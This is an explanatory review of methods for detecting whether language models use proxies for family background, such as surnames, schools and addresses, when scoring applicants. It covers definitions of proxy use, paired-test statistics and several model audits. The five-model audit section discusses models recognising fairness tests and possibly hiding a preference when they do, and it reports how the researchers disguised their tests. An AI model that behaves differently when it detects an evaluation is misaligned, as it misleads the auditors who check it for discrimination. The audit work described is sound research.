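# Detecting when language models use proxies for family background in judgments about individuals

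## Family background, its proxies, and what counts as using one

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Employers, lenders and schools now use them to read and score documents about people. As a model processes a document, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. Anything the model picks up about an applicant passes through these activations before it can affect the score.

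Application files contain a good deal of information about an applicant's family background, meaning the circumstances the person was born into: the parents' income, education and occupation, and the family's class, caste and ethnic origin. Applicants seldom state most of these facts, but other details correlate with them. A detail that correlates with an attribute the model does not see is a proxy for that attribute. A model may infer family background from a proxy and judge the applicant differently as a result, without any sign of this in its answer. Finding out whether this happens requires both experiments and a definition of "using a proxy", because researchers have defined the term in ways that lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

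### One file and what it reveals

In an invented example, a woman applies for a trainee post at a firm in Santiago, Chile. She has a surname common among the country's old elite families, went to a private school with high fees, lives in an expensive district, and mentions in her cover letter that her father is a notary.

Surnames in Santiago are unusually informative about social status. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) draws on earlier research that mapped the surnames of more than four million residents and found that high-status surnames formed a distinct cluster tied to a few elite neighbourhoods. This is a population-level pattern, and plenty of people with such a surname have no money. A surname can also indicate ancestry, so anyone who reacts to it may be reacting to ethnic origin, class, or both.

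The applicant's school is evidence of her parents' income, because it charges fees, and of her skills, because it taught her. Her address is weaker evidence about her family, since she may pay the rent herself, but lenders have long worried about it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the standard case, in which a bank's system learns from twenty years of data that people in one postcode tend to default, and the postcode happens to correlate with racial origin. Her father's job is itself part of her family background, which she has disclosed, so it is a proxy only for the rest, such as the family's income.

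We can calculate how much a cue reveals about family background. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants come from rich families. A particular school appears on the files of 30% of the rich applicants (60 people) and 2% of the others (16 people). Of the 76 applicants whose files list the school, 60 come from rich families, so seeing the school on a file raises the probability of a rich family from 20% to about 79%.

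Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, does the same calculation in odds. Before the school is known, the odds that an applicant's family is rich are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The school is 15 times as common among the rich (30% against 2%). Multiplying the odds by this ratio, called the Bayes factor, gives 3.75, which is again a probability of 79%. Odds are useful here because they separate the factor of 15, which describes the cue alone, from the final probability, which also depends on how common rich families are. If only 3% of applicants came from rich families, the same school would raise the probability to just 32%. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, argues on these grounds against flagging a proxy whenever it makes group membership 95% certain. Under that rule, a cue would need a factor of 19 when the group is half the population and about 614 when it is 3%, so the rule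 misses proxies for small groups.

The school's absence from a file is much less informative than its presence. Among the 924 files without it, 140 still belong to rich families, so its absence lowers the probability of a rich family only from 20% to 15%. When a file does list the school, a surname three times as common among the rich would raise the odds of a rich family from 3.75 to 11.25, a probability of 92%, but only if surname and school were unrelated within each group. In practice the same few families tend to have both, so a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be overconfident.

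### Four questions about a model

None of this arithmetic shows that a model does anything with the school. Four questions need separate answers.

1. **Association.** Does the model link the school with rich families when someone asks about it?
2. **Inference.** Does it apply that link to this applicant while it reads her file?
3. **Decision effect.** Does its rating change when only the school changes?
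4. **Warrant.** Is the change about as large as it should be, given what the school predicts about the outcome the employer cares about?

A model may correctly answer a quiz question about a school's link to family wealth but never use that fact when it scores files. It may infer that an applicant is probably rich and still give her the same rating, because her exam marks determine the rating. It may also favour the school without inferring anything about her parents, if its training text mentions the school's former pupils alongside words of praise.

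Abdullah X studied this gap for class rather than race. The study separates the association a model can express, the inference it gives when allowed to decline, and the effect on its decisions. When required to spread 100 points over levels of social status, Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the eight models, put 62 more points on high status for elite Chilean surnames than for common ones. Yet it rated otherwise identical applicants practically the same with either kind of surname.

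In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) raise the question of when a model's use of a cue is warranted. They point out that a changed rating can be a correct response to information or a mistaken response to a label. The two are distinguished by the reference weight, which is how far a decision should move with the cue given what the cue predicts. Researchers can measure this weight only in tests built for the purpose. Wu and Xiao call it excess when a model's decision moves further than the reference and a shortfall when it moves less. They leave open whether a given use is lawful or fair.

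### Three definitions that disagree

Computer scientists wrote the main formal definitions of proxy use in 2017. They had in mind loan and admissions models that take a short list of named inputs. An invented example helps to compare the definitions. Every applicant sits an exam. Her mark is her ability, plus 3 points if her family is rich, because rich parents pay for tutors, plus 5 points if she went to the expensive school, because it teaches well.

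Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask whether the same person would have received the same prediction had she belonged to a different group. Write A for the protected attribute, here a rich family, X for the rest of the file and Ŷ for the model's prediction. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every applicant, every prediction y and every value a′ that the attribute could take,

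P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

The notation A←a′ means setting the attribute A to a′ and letting everything it causes change too. To calculate the result, we estimate from the real file the hidden traits that the family did not cause, keep those traits fixed while switching the family, and then work out the school, exam mark and prediction that would have followed. For the applicant in Santiago, a poor family means no tutor and quite possibly a different school, and so up to 8 fewer points for the same ability. A model that rates people on the exam alone fails this test, even if it is never given the school's name.

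Kusner and colleagues accept that consequence. In their example, a borrower defaults because prejudiced employers would not hire people from the borrower's group. Even a perfect forecast of that default would be unfair by their definition, because it would carry the employers' prejudice into the lending decision. They also show that hiding the attribute can do harm. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars, and members of one racial group also like red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. A linear model given both race and car colour can price insurance fairly, but one given only colour overcharges the group. The surest way to satisfy the definition is to use nothing that the attribute causes. That rule is severe for family background, because parents influence almost everything on a CV.

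Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, let the auditor sort those consequences first. They draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables on it are resolving: the attribute influences them, but in a way the auditor accepts. Their example is the old admissions data from Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments; an auditor who accepts department choice as a legitimate reason treats it as resolving. Other variables are proxies, effects of the attribute that in the auditor's view should not move the prediction. A model shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows runs from the attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. It shows no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the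 proxy P, the prediction R has the same distribution:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

Here do(P = p) means setting the proxy by hand, regardless of what would normally have determined it, and letting the consequences follow.

Some variables are easy to classify. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of the game Candy Crush, which its example model uses only to approximate a person's sex. The school is harder to classify, because it both signals money and teaches physics. Suppose the auditor calls it a proxy, and attending it raises a child's exam mark by 5 points. A model that rates pupils on the exam alone then includes those 5 points in its ratings and fails the audit. To pass, it has to subtract 5 points from everyone who went there. Kilbertus and colleagues derive this kind of cancellation for linear models.

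Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the program. For them a model has proxy use when some intermediate step in its computation meets two conditions: its result is strongly associated with the attribute, and it influences the output. They measure the association between a step's result X and the attribute Z as

d(X, Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z).

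H(Z|X) is the remaining uncertainty about the family once you know the school, H(X|Z) is the remaining uncertainty about the school once you know the family, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The measure is 1 when each determines the other and 0 when they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the output changes when you replace the step's result for one random person with its result for another.

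Looking inside a model can reveal proxy use that doesn't show up in its outputs. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that sorts applicants by the racial make-up of their zip code, then evens out its figures by offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one. Loan offers are no longer associated with race, but the bank still sorts by race. Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition of proxy use based only on the function a program computes can meet four conditions that each look reasonable. Two of these are that replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it should not remove the proxy use, and that a model whose inputs are unrelated to the attribute should have none.

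For this school, however, their measure gives an oddly low association of about 0.10 with the numbers above, because most rich families use other schools and wealth therefore barely predicts attendance at this one. Influence is also low. A rule that admitted only this school's pupils would score 0.14, since two random applicants usually both went elsewhere and would both be rejected. Sharma's complaint about average measures applies here, since a cue can reveal a lot about the few people who have it and still look harmless overall. But if a model first groups all the expensive schools together, that grouping is a much stronger proxy, and the search by Datta and colleagues would examine it. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) explains the logic with a gym. A locker number reveals which changing room someone uses, and so their sex, but sex does not predict the locker number,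 so on the two-way measure the proxy is the changing room and not the locker.

The table applies each test to four ways of rating applicants in the invented world.

| How the model rates | Switch the school name, keep the exam mark | Proxy discrimination, with the school as proxy | Counterfactual fairness | Proxy use by association and influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam mark only | No change | Fails, by 5 points | Fails | None through the school |
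| Exam mark, plus 2 for the school | Rises by 2 | Fails, by 7 points | Fails | Only if an association of 0.10 counts |
| Exam mark, minus 5 for the school | Falls by 5 | Passes | Fails, by the 3 points from tutoring | Only if an association of 0.10 counts |
| Exam mark, minus 5 for the school and 3 for a rich family | Falls by 5 | Passes | Passes | Yes, the attribute itself is an input |

Every rating in the table uses family background or a proxy for it in at least one sense. The only rating that meets Kusner and colleagues' criterion is also the only one that requires information about the family's wealth. Tschantz points out that the effect of a cue with everything else fixed differs from its total effect, and that either can exist without the other. Most tests of language models measure the first effect. A matched-pair test gives the model two versions of one file that differ only in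 a cue, and the second column of the table shows the result for each rating. A model that shows no effect on such a test may still pass on the advantages of a rich family through exam marks, while a model that shows an effect may be correcting for those advantages.

The definitions also differ on whether the attribute has to cause the proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues require it, but Tschantz objects that ordinary usage does not. Surnames support the objection. Parents' income does not cause a surname, since both go back to earlier generations. Under the causal requirement, an elite surname would therefore not be a proxy for parental income, which seems wrong.

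Definitions also differ on whether it matters why the cue is useful. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) compares legal and technical definitions and reports the view of the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz that proxy discrimination occurs when a feature is predictive because of its link with the protected attribute. Tschantz gives an example that supports this view. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using race. By this standard, an employer who values the school because rich graduates bring in rich clients is discriminating by proxy, while one who values it for its physics teaching is not. Both shortlist the same people, so a matched-pair test cannot distinguish them. Tschantz concludes that there is no single clear definition of proxy discrimination, only a cluster of related concerns.

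### When the inference is accurate

Economists encountered the same problem in human employers decades earlier. In the taste-based account of discrimination, employers dislike a group and will pay to avoid its members. Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973) described what is now called statistical discrimination, in which the employer bears nobody ill will but cannot see how productive an applicant will be, and so uses what is known about the applicant's group. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) presents the two accounts side by side.

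Suppose a hiring test is an imperfect guide to ability, so that the best estimate gives 70% of the weight to the applicant's own score and 30% to the average of the applicant's group. Applicants from one group average 60 and those from another average 50. If one applicant from each group scores 58, the best estimate is 58.6 for the first and 55.6 for the second, and an employer who cares only about accuracy will prefer the first. A better test shrinks the gap because the group average gets less weight. Arrow's version adds that if employers expect little of a group and reward its members' training less, the members have less reason to train, and the belief becomes true.

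People have long disputed whether accurate inference of this kind wrongs the person from the lower group who scored 58. Its defenders note that every forecast about a person, including one based on the exam, generalises from other people. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who warn that withholding such variables often removes criteria with "demonstrable and justifiable relevance" to the decision.

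Critics reply that the applicant did not choose her parents and cannot change the average for people like her. In the school example, an employer who marks down everyone from the expensive school to help poorer applicants will penalise 16 of the school's 76 applicants for money their families never had. When many employers use the same model, those 16 may face the same mistake everywhere they apply.

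Whether a model can use a proxy for family background without doing wrong depends on why using one is objectionable. If the problem is error, better information fixes it, and a model that weighs a person's school exactly as the evidence supports does nothing wrong. If the problem is judging people by circumstances outside their control, an accurate inference is no better than an inaccurate one. Kusner and colleagues' definition leads to this second view. Measurement can settle how much weight a cue deserves as evidence, but not which view is right. It is still useful to people who hold either view, since hardly anyone defends giving a cue more weight than the evidence supports.

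### Whether anyone can change only the background

Most tests in this field rest on a counterfactual. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the standard view, in which testing whether race caused someone's treatment means asking how the person would have fared "had their race and only their race been different". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this question makes no sense even in principle, because a person's race can't be changed while everything else about them stays the same. History, housing, schooling and law made racial categories what they are, and those categories shape what everything else about a person means.

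Kohler-Hausmann's best example is a high-school diploma. A researcher tries to make a Black and a white applicant equal by putting the same diploma on both CVs. But decades of segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may read the two diplomas differently. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but a Black pupil at such a school still isn't in the same position as a white one. No choice is neutral, because each depends on a view about which differences ought to count. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) applies the argument to causal graphs like those above. A graph with an arrow from sex to choice of department implies that sex would still exist, with all its powers, if one removed the arrow.

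These works are about race and sex. Their argument also applies to class, probably more strongly, since it is hard to say what would remain of a privileged background without the school, the address, the tutoring and the parents' jobs.

The most direct reply is that the tests change a signal about the person, not the person. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses correspondence studies, in which researchers send employers matched CVs under different names. The researchers leave the applicant's race as it is and change a signal of it to what it would have been had the applicant belonged to the other group. Weinberger compares this with selling a genuine painting labelled as a forgery. Nobody can turn an original into a forgery, but a seller can change the label, and if the price falls, that shows buyers care about authenticity.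 The test works even though the value of authenticity is a social creation.

The reply seems right for language models, within limits. A model's only information about the applicant is a text, and an experimenter can change one line of it and leave the rest alone. But Weinberger requires the signal to carry information about the category in question and not about others, and sets aside cases such as redlining, where lenders act on an indirect proxy like the neighbourhood, as more complicated.

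Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, examine the first of those limits. Researchers often say that they measure the effect of perceiving race with socio-economic status held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find it implausible that people perceive race without forming beliefs about socio-economic status. If people do form such beliefs, holding status fixed removes part of what is being studied. The same overlap complicates tests for family background. Swapping a typically white name for a typically Black one may pick up a reaction to presumed poverty, and swapping an expensive school for a cheap one may pick up a reaction to presumed race. Kohler-Hausmann calls such experiments "important and valuable" but objects to treating the result as a pure effect of race that needs no further argument. A matched-pair test can show that a model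 responds to a cue, but calling that response discrimination requires the further claim that the two files deserved the same rating.

### Which laws cover family background

Some laws against discrimination explicitly cover family background. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both list social origin, property and birth. The International Labour Organization's 1958 convention on discrimination at work lists social origin. South Africa's constitution includes social origin and birth, and India's forbids the state to discriminate by caste. Chile's 2012 anti-discrimination law covers socio-economic situation. France's Labour Code even lists a person's family name and place of residence, so two of the cues in the Santiago file would themselves be forbidden grounds there.

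Many of the laws that bind private employers and lenders protect race but not class. The EU's equality directives cover racial and ethnic origin but not social origin. Class is not among the nine protected characteristics in Britain's Equality Act. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Protection against caste discrimination varies. Seattle explicitly banned it in 2023, while British claimants have had to argue that caste is an aspect of ethnic origin.

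American law also distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker uses the protected attribute or a stand-in for it, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. An employer that prefers applicants from expensive schools could face a disparate-impact claim if that preference excluded Black applicants at a higher rate. A poor white applicant rejected because of the same preference would have no claim under Title VII. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows, but workers can still bring such cases themselves.

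## How a matched-pair test is built and what can distort it

Social scientists have used matched-pair tests since the 1960s to study discrimination by employers and landlords, because ordinary employment records are not enough to establish it. An employer sees more of an applicant than a researcher does, so two workers who look alike in a survey may have looked quite different to the person hiring. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing the applicants and varying one detail.

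Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, sending most employers two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. The gap was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of experience. For 88% of the advertisements, employers treated the two groups alike, usually by calling nobody. The gap came from the rest, where employers favoured the white names in 111 cases and the Black names in 46.

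While that experiment tested for the effect of race, Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, tested for the effect of class, using 316 invented applications to law firms. According to ABA Journal's *Like polo and sailing?*, the higher-class applicants listed sailing, polo and classical music, and the lower-class applicants listed track and field, pick-up soccer and country music. The higher-class applicants had also won an athletic award, and the lower-class applicants an award for athletes on financial aid. The firms offered 22 interviews: 13 to higher-class men, 5 to lower-class women, 3 to higher-class women and 1 to a lower-class man. If the four groups were equal in size, the rates were roughly 16%, 6%, 4% and 1%.

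Pooling men and women would give 16 interviews to the privileged applicants and 6 to the others, hiding that the advantage went only to men. Privileged men received 13 interviews and the other men received 1, a gap that is hard to dismiss even with so few interviews. Among women, the counts were 3 and 5, a difference that could easily be chance. In a follow-up survey experiment and interviews, lawyers saw higher-class applicants as a better fit for their firms but doubted that higher-class women were committed to demanding careers. The design also changed several details at once, which makes the class signal strong but leaves it unclear whether polo or sailing produced the effect. The financial-aid award also comes close to stating the family's income.

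### What else a name conveys

A name is a convenient cue because a researcher can swap it without changing the rest of the file. But an employer who reads "Latoya" might react to her race or to a guess that she grew up poor. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this using Massachusetts birth records, which gave the mother's education for each first name. Among Black girls in general, 70% had mothers who had finished high school, but among those with the names in the experiment only 61% did. Among white girls, the figures were 84% in general and 92% for those with the experiment's names. The gap between Black and white girls was therefore 31 points for the names in the experiment, but only 14 points in general.

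If class had driven the callbacks, names more common among children of better-educated mothers should have done better than other names of the same race and sex. They did slightly worse in all four groups. But each group had only eight or nine names, and none of the four correlations between mothers' education and callbacks was distinguishable from chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that a better address helped Black names no more than white ones, which is odd if the names mainly signalled poverty. They concluded that class explained little of the gap.

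The birth-record check assumes that employers' impressions of names match the facts about them. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) measured people's impressions directly in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, using five surveys in which 11,530 respondents in the United States gave 151,899 judgments of 1,000 names. Respondents guessed that people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with white or Asian names, and they put people with Hispanic names lower still. Telling respondents a person's education level did not remove the difference in perceived class between Black and white names, although an Ivy League degree made it much smaller. So a test that swaps white and Black names probably also changes presumed family background, at least for human readers, and listing the same degree on both résumés doesn't fully prevent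 this.

Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most of them also strongly signal age. Respondents were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black, and their guesses about age matched real birth years poorly. A researcher who uses birth records to choose names of equal age may therefore still create a difference in perceived age.

Researchers can reduce these problems by using existing ratings to choose names that differ in perceived race but are similar in other respects. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, published ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, and ratings of 336 of the first names on 26 other characteristics. Even names of the same race and gender varied widely on these characteristics. Using several names per group also helps, because single names can give erratic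 results. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, employers called back 2.2% of applicants named Aisha and 9.6% of those named Ebony, and much of that difference may be due to chance.

Elite surnames tend to be rare, so a model that favours them over common surnames might simply favour rare ones. Abdullah X, who tested Chilean surnames, therefore added as a control a third set of rare surnames with no particular status. If a model also treats elite surnames differently from these rare ones, rarity is not the explanation.

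All these ratings come from people, and a model may not have the same associations, so it is sensible to ask the model in a separate session what it links with each cue. If it doesn't connect a surname with wealth, a test with that surname can't reveal much about how it treats wealthy people.

### Building the files and asking the question

A matched-pair test starts with base profiles, which are realistic files without the cue. Bertrand and Mullainathan adapted real résumés from job sites and moved them between cities to protect their owners. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had a language model write résumés for 14 jobs in India. Each job had a baseline résumé with exactly the required qualifications and 14 variants that lacked up to three of these or had up to three extra ones, for 210 résumés in all. Fifteen specialists compared some of the variants with their baselines,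 and about 80% of their judgments agreed with the intended order. Any claim about how a model responds to background assumes that it responds to merit at all, and researchers can use a set like this to test that assumption.

Using a model to write the files is cheap, but if it writes the rich and poor applicants' résumés separately, it may make one applicant sound more capable. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, therefore write a neutral résumé first and add the cue in a second step. They also recommend using a different model family for the scoring, since a model may rate its own style of writing more highly. Their base candidates include people who don't suit the job, because a cue can raise a weak applicant's score as well as lower a good one's.

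The researcher then inserts each version of the cue into every base file. Skipping some combinations can produce a false result, as it did in one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, an audit of five models by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026). To save requests, they gave each application only some of the names, and the schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, applications with Black names averaged 2.96 out of 5, and those with white names averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to incur a penalty of about a third of a standard deviation. The apparent penalty almost disappeared when they compared the same applications under both wordings.

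The form of the question matters more than one might expect. Roy and colleagues had four open-weight models judge the same résumés in six ways:

- a decision to shortlist or reject;
- a grade from 1 to 5;
- a score from 0 to 100;
- a checklist of qualifications;
- a choice between two candidates;
- a ranking of four.

Removing two required qualifications lowered the 0–100 score from the model Nemotron-3-Ultra in 13 of the 14 jobs, but didn't lower its shortlisting rate in any of them. Another model, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer an average score of 72.0, which fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. It shortlisted every version every time. A yes-or-no test on such files would find no effect of family background even if background strongly influenced the model's judgment. Scores are more sensitive, but a difference in scores matters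 to applicants only if it moves some of them across a cutoff. The cutoff that best matched each model's own shortlisting ranged from 53 to 73, so a 5-point gap does not mean the same thing in different models.

Models can also give different answers to the same request. Researchers usually limit this by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but models running on a company's servers still vary a little. With only one run per version, a changed decision may have nothing to do with the cue. The simplest way to check for this is to submit the same file twice and count how often the decision changes. Roy and colleagues ran each résumé 20 times.

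### Counting the flips

Suppose a model reads 1,000 invented files, each in two versions, one naming an expensive school and the other an ordinary one. The results might look like this.

| | Shortlists the ordinary-school version | Rejects the ordinary-school version |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortlists the expensive-school version** | 480 | 40 |
| **Rejects the expensive-school version** | 20 | 460 |

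The model shortlists 520 applicants with the expensive school and 500 with the ordinary one, a gap of 2 percentage points. In 940 pairs the school made no difference to the decision. The other 60 contain all the evidence about direction: 40 flipped towards the expensive school and 20 against it. If the school had no effect, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 60 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b flips one way and c the other,

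χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 ≈ 6.67.

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 100 times (p ≈ 0.01). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. Bertrand and Mullainathan compare 111 advertisements with 46 in the same way.

Ignoring the pairing would discard most of this information. Comparing 520 out of 1,000 with 500 out of 1,000, as if the two sets came from different applicants, gives p ≈ 0.37. For this reason, Yashwant and colleagues complain that standard fairness software doesn't handle paired data. When the model gives scores instead of decisions, the analyst analyzes the difference within each pair.

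The same gap is harder to detect when the model is erratic. If 240 decisions had flipped towards the expensive school and 220 against it, the gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would fall to 400/460, or 0.87, and p would rise to about 0.35.

McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. That assumption fails if a researcher makes 1,000 pairs from a dozen base files, because one unusual file can then produce many of the flips. Vohra and Ravikiran handle this with regression models that let each file and each name have its own typical rating. A researcher who runs many tests should also expect some false alarms. Of 36 comparisons with no real effect, one or two would reach p < 0.05 by chance, so auditors apply a stricter threshold to the whole set.

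### What a null result can establish

If the 60 flips had split 30 to 30, the test would have found no significant effect, but that alone would not show that the school has no effect. A small test usually finds no significant effect, whatever the model does. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any effect is too small to matter. The researcher sets a margin beforehand, the largest effect that would be too small to matter, and tests whether the data rule out a larger effect in either direction. They do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

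With 30 flips each way in 1,000 pairs, that interval runs from about −1.3 to +1.3 points. This is within a margin of 2 points, so the researcher can report that any effect is negligible. With 9 flips each way in 300 pairs, the gap is still zero and the flip rate is the same, but the interval runs from −2.3 to +2.3 points, so the researcher can only say that the test was too small.

The detection limit is the smallest true effect that a test would find, by convention, 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 2.2 points for the test with 1,000 pairs. A report of no effect is hard to interpret without the detection limit.

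Researchers have to choose the margin themselves, because statistical methods can't determine it. Abdullah X chose 0.10 standard deviations, and Vohra and Ravikiran used effect sizes from an earlier study. An employer with 100,000 applicants might object to a margin of even 1 percentage point, since it would allow a cue to decide the outcome for 1,000 people.

### An audit of five models

In a study of how models allocate charitable aid, Martin Lukk found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran set out to test this claim. If it were true in general, the format of the question could explain why audits of language models contradict each other.

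Their audit covered hiring, lending and emergency triage, with 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They combined 12 base profiles in each domain with 40 names from Elder and Hayes's list, five for each combination of gender and race or ethnicity (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian). The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed. The audit measured race, ethnicity and gender, but had no separate measure of class.

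None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point scale, about half the difference Lukk had found, and the gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 percentage points. The rating difference may be real but is negligible by the chosen standard. Its 95% interval barely excluded zero before correction, and the equivalence test put its upper limit at 0.084 points, within the 0.090-point margin.

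The ranking results were less precise. At first, the uncertainty range included the largest penalty Lukk had reported, 0.067 of a position. Vohra and Ravikiran then collected 12,000 more ranked places for the hiring test, which let them put an upper limit of 0.052 on any penalty there. They disclosed that they had decided on this extension after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the audit would probably miss a penalty of the disputed size in either.

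They also tested the audit itself by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The audit estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but their intervals included zero. The audit can therefore detect larger disparities, but it can't rule out effects as small as the ones in dispute. Planting a disparity is also useful when testing for family background, since it needs no assumptions about the model.

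The models gave every candidate the same rank whenever the four applications differed only in the name. They also tied every group whose members shared a race and gender and differed only in their hobbies or between comparable neighbourhoods, so the ties are weak evidence that the models recognised the test and hid a preference. The instructions allowed ties and the applications were otherwise identical, so a tie was the obvious answer. Showing a model two résumés side by side that differ only in the school will probably reveal equally little about its preferences.

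To get useful rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications, and balanced the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. They then asked the models what the requests were for. When answering in their own words, the models described 89% of the undisguised comparisons as fairness or bias tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When given a multiple-choice question, they chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of control comparisons with no demographic contrast, so the format evidently suggested the answer. When asked an open question about applications they had rated one at a time, the models never mentioned a fairness test, which is one reason to show a model one file at a time.

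Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge several limits. Names were the only cue, and they did not check how well each model picked up what the names signalled. They could not separate race from the class that a name suggests, so opposite reactions to the two might cancel out. They used only twelve profiles per domain. They also allowed ties, so they did not reproduce the forced ranking in earlier audits, which may have caused some of the reversal. In most runs, they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In a small rerun of two models with reasoning on, the rating advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

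### Order and presentation

The largest effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings came from the order of the list. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a position, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects was within the range of chance, so list order mattered about as much as demographics, or more.

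Roy and colleagues found much stronger order effects, and in the opposite direction. All four of their models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the best candidate did best when listed last. Because the direction differs between studies, no standard correction will work. Researchers have to show the candidates in every order or balance the orders across the test. Otherwise, a test that always lists the applicant from the expensive school first will mix the effect of the school with the effect of position.

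Roy and colleagues also tested surnames as a cue to family background. They gave some versions of each résumé surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, and gave the rest other Indian surnames. Neither scores nor shortlisting differed statistically significantly between the two groups. Scores for individual names sometimes differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname they classified as Scheduled Caste or Tribe, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. But Roy and colleagues picked out such cases afterwards from a great many combinations, and some differences favoured the protected groups.

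In a parallel test with American and South Asian first names, three of the models again showed no significant differences, while Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Averaging the four models' results would have partly hidden these differences. Roy and colleagues caution that the absence of significant differences does not make the other models neutral.

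Changes with no demographic content can greatly affect decisions. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five ways: as bullet points, with padding, as paragraphs, in polished prose typical of AI, and with the jumbled layout of text extracted from a document by software. An automatic check discarded versions that changed the facts. Each model scored the résumés one at a time, and Chen and Xiao then used the scores to determine which of two candidates ranked higher.

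Rewriting both résumés in a new style changed the outcome in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B identified the stronger candidate most often, 78% of the time, but still changed its verdict in 29.6% of comparisons. Some of these changes were between a tie and a preference, not full reversals. The six models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and far weaker than the best current systems, so the rates may well be lower in the models that large employers use.

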